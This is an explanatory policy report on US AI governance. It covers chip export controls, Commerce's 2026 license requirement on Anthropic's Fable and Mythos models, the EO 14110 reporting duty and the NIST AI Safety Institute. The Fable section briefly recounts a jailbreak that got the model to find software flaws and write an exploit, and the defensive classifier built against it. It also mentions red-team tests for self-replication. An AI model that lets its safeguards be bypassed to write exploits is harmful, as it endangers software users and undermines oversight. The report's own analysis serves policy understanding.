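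BIS also set a second, lower tier of controls for less dense chips. Export Compliance Daily gives its limits as a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS added this tier because chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training AI with military applications. For some of these chips, sellers could notify BIS in advance instead of filing a full license application, and CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls the result a "gray zone".

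| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | License for China under 2022 rule? | Under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| Half an A100 (hypothetical) | 2,496 | 300 | 6.04 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The last row is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision. Rhodium Group's *All In* had described the new rules as a signal to chip companies that developing a high-performance chip for the Chinese market was not worthwhile, because the rules would eventually cover it. The H20 scored 32 points below the bottom of the second tier, and its large area kept its density low. Its fast links and high memory bandwidth made it good at running models that had already been trained. The Trump administration required a license for it in April 2025 and relented in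 July.

The revision also extended the license requirement to several dozen other countries, because BIS worried that Chinese buyers would get chips through them. BIS would usually approve sales there, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That exception kept Chinese companies from simply ordering chips through subsidiaries abroad.

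### Memory, the diffusion rule and the turn toward sales

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Without it, much of the processor's speed is wasted. BIS restricted sales of this memory to China on December 2, 2024, more than two years after the first chip rule. The restriction was part of a package that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls a bombshell. Buchanan thinks the government should have acted on memory earlier.

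In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule divided the world into three tiers and added checks against smuggling, as ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* explains. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most of the world fell in the middle tier, which capped how many advanced chips each country could import, though trusted data center operators could apply to exceed the caps.

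The diffusion rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used for the reporting requirement in his 2023 executive order. The rationale was that keeping China from buying the chips to train a frontier model would achieve little if someone could send it the trained weights.

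Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so the control on model weights never had any practical effect. Officials called the rule too bureaucratic and said it would damage relations with dozens of countries.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. That chip scores over 15,000 on the 2022 scale, more than three times the threshold.

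*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. On November 16, Commerce issued an interim rule addressing a gap in the original controls that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centers outside China. Members of both parties want to go further in the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

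The 2022 controls are still in force in late 2026. The Commerce Department has opened a way to export some chips through licensing, but few, if any, have been delivered so far.

### Did the controls work?

The controls made it harder for Chinese developers to get the best chips. Smuggling chips and renting them in other countries are evidence of this, since there would be little reason to do either if the chips were easy to buy at home. How much the controls slowed Chinese AI is far less certain, because no one can observe how it would have developed with unrestricted access.

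Smuggling began early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* put the number of restricted chips already in China around the time of the 2023 revision at 40,000 to 50,000, enough for several large training clusters. Commerce later approved 880,000 chips, about twenty times as many, so the government's licensing decisions could matter much more than smuggling.

Commenters complained that the 2022 rule was complicated and that companies had no time to study it, and some wanted a longer delay before it took effect. BIS replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. This is a good argument for issuing the first rule quickly, but it also counts against how slowly the later ones came, because Chinese companies had a year to buy A800s and more than two years to buy high-bandwidth memory.

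The controls have worked less well on chipmaking equipment. Jordan Schneider, the ChinaTalk interviewer, told Buchanan that exports of this equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Schneider blamed the practice of restricting individual factories, since a company could have one factory on the list and an unlisted one across the street. Buchanan said the more aggressive choice would have been to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment as well, which would have been close to a blanket ban. The administration instead negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, and the Dutch agreed in March 2023 to restrict exports of some of their more advanced machines.

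The equipment sales bear directly on the best-known objection to the whole policy, which CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* sets out. Before 2022, Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's products were better, and they could not improve their products because they had too few customers. According to the objection, the United States gave them the customers and revenue they lacked when it banned Nvidia's best chips. CSIS finds this reasoning sound but does not accept that it makes the policy a mistake. The obvious reply is that a designer with plenty of customers still needs a factory, and the same package kept Chinese designers out of foreign factories and restricted the machines needed for Chinese ones. But that reply works only if the equipment controls were effective, and they let more through than any other part of the system.

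Other critics thought the government could not enforce such rules. Buchanan calls this the best counterargument, though he says he never heard anyone make it at the time. He accepts that BIS is "chronically underfunded" and that buyers can use subsidiaries to get around the rules, but he thinks the government should respond by building a stronger agency.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and large Nvidia customer, suggests that money was only part of the problem. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List only on November 23, 2026.

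American industry worried about losing sales to foreign rivals. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese products would replace basic American ones. Bureau of Industry and Security officials replied that they shared the concern about the United States acting alone and had narrowed some controls. They rejected the complaint that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but they did simplify the chip calculation.

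Buchanan says the group should have used performance density from the start, which would have prevented the year of A800 sales. He also says that even a successful policy only buys time. If the United States gains a lead and fails to use it, he says, "we get zero points". By using the lead, he mainly means getting American models to the military and intelligence agencies.

He was more confident about the politics. In late 2025 he told ChinaTalk that a bipartisan consensus was forming and that even lobbying had not overcome it. The H200 decision came at about the same time.

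### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

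Lutnick's order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country. BIS had left deemed exports out of its 2022 chip controls, but Lutnick expressly included them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone, including American customers.

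#### What set it off

The best-documented trigger is a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the information to the government. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* adds that the NSA had raised a similar concern, and that officials also objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they believed had ties to China.

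Anthropic argued that the jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, was minor. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the Amazon researchers got Fable to find a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Those models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so China already had that particular ability.

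Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also says that the government's testers at CAISI considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public cannot check this against CAISI's findings because, Transformer reported, the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments that month. Still, Anthropic named the models it tested, which makes its conclusion fairly easy to challenge, and the government never published a competing account. Anthropic's tests do not address the separate worry about the South Korean company.

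#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

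Mayer Brown's lawyers see several problems with applying these provisions to a model. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name any item that Mythos or Fable was necessary for. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but he applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

A further problem was that Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet to a computer that Anthropic controls, which returns the answers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.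 Even the diffusion rule had covered only weights. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it went beyond what the statute allows.

The episode also seemed inconsistent with Executive Order 14409, in which Trump had set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models ten days earlier. His commerce secretary was now using a compulsory power on a model already in use. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process under a statute. It warned that applying Lutnick's standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

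#### How it ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the license requirement on Mythos for an approved list of users, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list includes more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. He did not mention Fable. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had been asked to do so but was not subject to a license requirement.

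Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable returned to general use on July 1. Anthropic still had to coordinate wider access to Mythos with the government.

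In return, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with, and computing power for research. It also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity. The promises cover future models as well as these two.

Anyone can check a chip's specifications against the 2023 rule, but the 2026 letters give developers no similar way to tell whether a model is covered. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could fix this by publishing technical criteria for the models that concern it. Lutnick could still act again without such criteria. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Reuters' reporting, notes that he reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments.

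## Company pledges and the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order

In June 2026, the government learned of a weakness in Anthropic's Fable model from the chief executive of Amazon. In 2023, the Biden administration had tried to get this kind of information directly from developers. That July, it persuaded leading companies to promise to test their models and share what they learned. In October, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers to report, and the requirement lasted about a year.

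### The July 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The companies made eight promises, three of which mattered most for security:

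- **Testing.** They would have insiders and outsiders red-team new models before release. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias and discrimination.
- **Model security.** They would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit who could reach them, and set up programs to detect insider threats.
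- **Information sharing.** They would tell each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days later, partly for this purpose.

The other promises dealt with rewarding people who report flaws, labeling AI-generated audio and images, publishing each model's abilities and limits, researching social harms, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

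The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and all others then on the market. The White House set no deadlines and named nobody to check compliance. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the commitments let companies choose what to share and when.

The most thorough audit of the pledges was *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was 53%. For model weight security, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

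When a company scored zero on that test, outsiders had no evidence of whether it had protected its weights. A zero is consistent with good security, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. The government was in much the same position as outsiders unless a company chose to tell it more.

### What Biden ordered companies to report

Biden organized *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) around eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Most of the order assigns tasks to federal agencies, many with deadlines. These tasks included testing guidance from NIST and the memorandum that became NSM-25. Section 4.2, by contrast, required the commerce secretary to impose duties on private companies within 90 days.

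The first duty fell on companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. They had to keep the government informed about three things:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to make it safer.

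Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. All four correspond closely to items on the testing list in the July commitments. The main July item left out was bias and discrimination, which Biden dealt with elsewhere in the order.

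Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of tests they had conducted but did not require them to conduct any, so a developer that did not test for biological risk had no results on it to report. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report that a particular capability had emerged.

The second duty applied to individuals and organizations that acquired, developed or possessed large computing clusters, even if they trained no models. They had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

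#### The thresholds

Biden left the commerce secretary to define which models and clusters were covered, but set thresholds to apply until then:

| What triggered a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations |
| Having a computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

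Models trained on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA and protein sequences) are usually far smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered any that existed at the time.

A cluster running at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs get perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The government could therefore learn from the cluster reports who had the hardware to cross the model threshold fairly quickly.

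At 16 bits per number, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^20 operations per second. At 8 bits, the chips run twice as fast, so about 50,000 are enough. The order did not specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 of these chips could reasonably have wondered whether it had to report.

Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could help with cyber attacks. He based this plan on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as he explained in his letter to Congress, printed with the order in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

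### Why the Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so Biden used an existing one, the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. He relied on a part of the act that lets a president require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The act is best known for letting a president make companies put government contracts first.

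The act had several practical advantages. A president had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS. BIS regularly surveyed defense-related industries, and the budget office had approved those surveys as a group, so BIS could use an existing process. The act also generally keeps companies' answers confidential, which was important to developers worried about trade secrets.

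The Defense Production Act's fines were small for companies of this size. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Defense Production Act also allows up to a year in prison, which would presumably be a stronger deterrent for executives.

BIS still had to connect chatbots to defense production, and it did so in the proposed rule it published in the Federal Register (2024). BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles, radar and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models and whether it should encourage more. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone,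 and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

Finally, BIS argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use these models to develop weapons, so defense planners needed to see companies' test results to prepare. Of its arguments, this was the closest to the public debate about AI risk.

### Working out a model's compute

Developers and researchers usually estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple formula:

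compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token a model processes during training, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. In its proposal, BIS also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

Meta published both of the numbers needed for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

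6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's Llama, one of the largest models of 2024, used 38% of the training compute that would have triggered the executive order's reporting duty. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Llama did cross the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) compares with Biden's.

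| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |

DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula should use 37 billion.

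The biological threshold of 10^23 operations was easier to cross. EvolutionaryScale reported using about ten times that many, roughly 10^24, to train the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024.

In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reported that no known model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok 3 that month, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that the model's training compute was several times the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, also released that month, probably exceeded it too. The leading models since then have very likely all exceeded it, but their developers seldom publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of training.

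Trump revoked the order before these models came out, but xAI and OpenAI did most of the training while it was in force. Section 4.2 covered planned and ongoing training as well as finished models, so the threshold applied to more models than those released before the revocation.

### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Hoover Institution event that the administration would use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest models, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The same day, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential, so the public does not know whether they contained anything alarming.

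Biden wanted continuing reports rather than a one-time survey, so on September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

Suppose a company planned in April to start a training run in August that would use 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to email BIS by April 15, because the notice due that day covered plans through October 15. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix any incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. Once the company had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

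BIS could ask about anything related to a model's safety and reliability, or to activities and risks that raised national security concerns. This gave officials more freedom than the list in Biden's order. LawAI considers this power the main difference from the voluntary commitments, because BIS rather than the company would choose what to collect, and a refusal could bring penalties.

BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. The new definition would raise the minimum link speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but no longer require all the machines to be in one data center. BIS would survey models trained on biological data separately.

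BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds, and that all the reporting together would take 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The rule would have covered American companies, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States, but not a Chinese developer working in China.

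The public comment period closed on October 11, 2024. After reading the comments, LawAI thought that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump won the election that November.

### What happened to the duty and the proposal

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's actions. BIS had proposed a reporting rule but had not made it final. Because a proposed rule is not binding, developers no longer had to send regular reports.

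BIS seems to have abandoned the proposal without formally withdrawing it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Commerce Department's 2025 regulatory agenda, as summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. That summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission is suggestive but not conclusive. The proposal is also missing from the completed actions in the *Regulatory Reform Report* from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations.

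The underlying power outlasted Biden's order because it comes from the Defense Production Act, and Barack Obama delegated it to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order. A president could therefore tell BIS to survey developers again without a new law, provided that Congress keeps the act in force.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers lapsed in October and November 2025 because Congress had not renewed them. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service gave their next expiry date as September 30, 2026. A House committee had voted 41–0 that April for a bill to extend them to 2031. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000, which is still very little for a frontier developer.

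### Was it a good way to learn about frontier models?

#### Stretching a production law

Critics thought Biden had used a law about military supplies to regulate a consumer technology. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, contrasts the order's concern about broad social harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, with its reliance on a "Cold War–era law" meant to protect national defense.

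That contrast weakens section 4.2 less than the order as a whole, because Biden did not use the Defense Production Act for his measures on discrimination. The act also defines national defense broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and it lets a president require information from "any person" when he considers it necessary to administer the act. BIS therefore had a strong case for asking who was building powerful models and how well those developers protected them.

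The legal case was weaker for some of the other questions. BIS says its industry surveys usually cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. Test results on whether a model can copy itself are very different from those topics, and quarterly reports with no end date look more like regulation than a study. BIS could answer that a military needs to know whether its software will work reliably, but that argument is stronger for models the Pentagon might buy than for every model above a threshold. No court ruled on the issue.

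#### Compute as a measure of danger

Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. California governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that used the same 10^26 figure. He warned that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

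DeepSeek V3 shows why this objection is serious. It performed about as well as leading American models of 2024 on many tests, but its training took only about 3% of the compute needed to trigger a report. Developers can also improve a finished model by training it further on a narrow task or giving it more time to work on each answer. BIS counted fine-tuning as training, but the extra compute used to answer users would not count. As these methods improve, a fixed threshold catches fewer dangerous models.

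Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that compute was only a first filter. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training begins, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested, and officials can check the estimate against the developer's chips and electricity use. A high threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Biden did not expect the 10^26 threshold to work forever, since he told the commerce secretary to update the thresholds regularly.

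Some researchers would prefer a different measure. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for basing regulation on how autonomously a system operates. Trump chose another measure in June 2026, when he ordered a classified process for selecting models by their cyber capability. This measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it gives the government less warning, and a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

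Compute was a sensible measure for finding out who was building what. Crossing the threshold required only a report, so including a harmless model meant some paperwork. The objections would be much stronger if crossing it had required a license or stopped a release. Missing a dangerous model was the more serious error, and a lower threshold would have reduced that risk. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, Meta would have had to report on Llama.

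#### No power to act on a report

Section 4.2 gave the government no way to delay or block a model, regardless of what a company reported. A developer could tell BIS that its model helped novices make biological weapons and then release it the next day. BIS gave examples of how it might respond, such as considering new defense investments, working to counter the dangerous capability, or trying to ensure that companies had adequate safeguards, but it did not identify any power to impose those safeguards.

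In July 2024, while the reporting duty was in force, Wasil and colleagues still saw critical gaps in the government's ability to detect threats. They wanted officials to interview employees of frontier developers regularly and to place auditors inside the companies, much as nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. They also wanted response plans and emergency drills. In their loss-of-control scenario, worried employees know about the danger but not whom to tell, a problem that quarterly answers written by the company would not solve.

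The best defense of the reporting duty is that information is useful even when it comes with no new power to act on it. Officials who know about a dangerous model can warn the agencies that protect hospitals or power grids, press the company to wait, or look for an existing law that applies. Lutnick turned to an existing law in 2026 when he used export controls, but the law fit poorly, which shows the risk of leaving the response until later.

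### What developers have to report in late 2026

Voluntary federal arrangements have replaced the reporting duty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and from regulators of particular industries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AI action plan Trump's advisers published in July 2025 also imposed no obligations on developers. Developers can submit models for review under the June 2026 order, and six have made promises in the September accord, but neither requires a company to tell the federal government that it is about to train a larger model.

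States had begun to act while Biden's order was still in force. Legislators introduced almost 700 AI-related bills in 45 states in 2024, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated*. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* attributes some of this activity to Congress's difficulty in passing its own law.

The closest replacement is a California law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order and the bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally.

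Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto helped prepare for the law. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable events, because too many minor reports could hide the important ones. It also wanted policy to account for models that companies use internally before release.

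California's law is harder to undo than section 4.2 because it is a statute, and it lets the public read the companies' safety frameworks. But it doesn't require companies to report large computing clusters or give advance notice of a training run, and the information goes to a state emergency office rather than to federal officials with security clearances. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

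Under the EU's AI Act, American developers that offer a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 training operations or learning that they will. The US Commerce Department has no right to an equivalent notice.

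## The AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department

Since November 2023, the Commerce Department has had a small office within NIST where developers can voluntarily bring new models. The department cannot require developers to tell it about them. In mid-2026, Transformer described the office's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and noted that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies was legally obliged to listen to them.

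### Why the institute went to NIST

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in London on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Governments were meeting that week at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety, and Britain was setting up its own institute. Biden's order gave NIST a list of tasks, including developing guidelines for red-teaming, but did not mention an institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo created one to carry out those tasks.

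The institute's legal basis was NIST's general authority, which allows NIST to test chatbots but does not require it to have such an institute. A commerce secretary can therefore rename the institute, change its tasks or replace its director without asking Congress, and Trump's officials have done all three.

NIST was an attractive place to put the institute partly because it cannot punish companies. A company that shows a regulator an unfinished product risks having the findings used in an enforcement case, so its lawyers will want to limit what the regulator sees. NIST had also run voluntary tests for decades. Developers of face recognition software, for example, send it their algorithms because customers read its rankings. NIST runs the algorithms on its own photographs and publishes the error rates.

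Frontier developers had less reason to take part in testing than face recognition companies, which may lose sales if they skip NIST's tests. Few people consider government testing when choosing a chatbot. The institute could offer developers skilled testers and, through other agencies, some knowledge they lacked, but it could not require access to a model or delay a release because of what it found.

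NIST was also far removed from senior decision-makers. The institute's director reported to the director of NIST, who reported to the commerce secretary, and only the secretary dealt regularly with the president. NIST was short of money, too. In March 2024, shortly after Biden had asked the agency to help make AI safe, the *Washington Post* described mold and leaking ceilings in its buildings.

### Kelly, Christiano and the first year

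Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director in February 2024. Kelly, a White House economic adviser, had helped write the executive order. Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's voluntary AI risk framework, became chief technology officer.

The appointment of Paul Christiano as head of AI safety caused a dispute before he started. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on getting language models to follow human intentions, and had helped develop the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. By early 2024, very few people had done that kind of testing.

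He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. In 2023 he said on a podcast that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that some NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared that his associations would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity, and they complained that the department had rushed the hiring without keeping them informed.

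In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties raised similar doubts about the field in a letter to NIST about reports that the institute planned to fund outside safety research. They argued that much of this research was self-referential and had not faced criticism from experts in other fields. This was a more substantial complaint than the objection to Christiano's social circle, and a serious one for an agency whose reputation rests on careful measurement.

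Raimondo announced his appointment anyway that April. No wave of resignations followed, and he was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, after a change of president and several changes of director. His critics also found little to object to in the institute's early work, because it dealt mostly with people misusing models, one of the less speculative areas of AI safety.

Kelly set out the institute's plans in a strategic vision in May 2024. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the organizations working on them. The first goal covered testing models and finding better ways to test them, since there were no agreed methods for measuring most of the risks. Kelly argued that safety work also helps innovation, because people adopt technology they trust. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024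 she also emphasized watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it.

#### The consortium and the misuse guidance

In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations to help the institute. It included the leading AI developers and civil society groups. Members signed research agreements with NIST and worked in groups on subjects such as red-teaming, capability tests and synthetic content. The consortium gave the institute free expertise, but it also let companies help write the guidance on how to test their own products.

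The main piece of guidance was a draft on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models, which the institute published in July 2024. It asked developers to work through seven objectives:

1. Anticipate how someone might misuse a model before building it, using estimates from earlier models.
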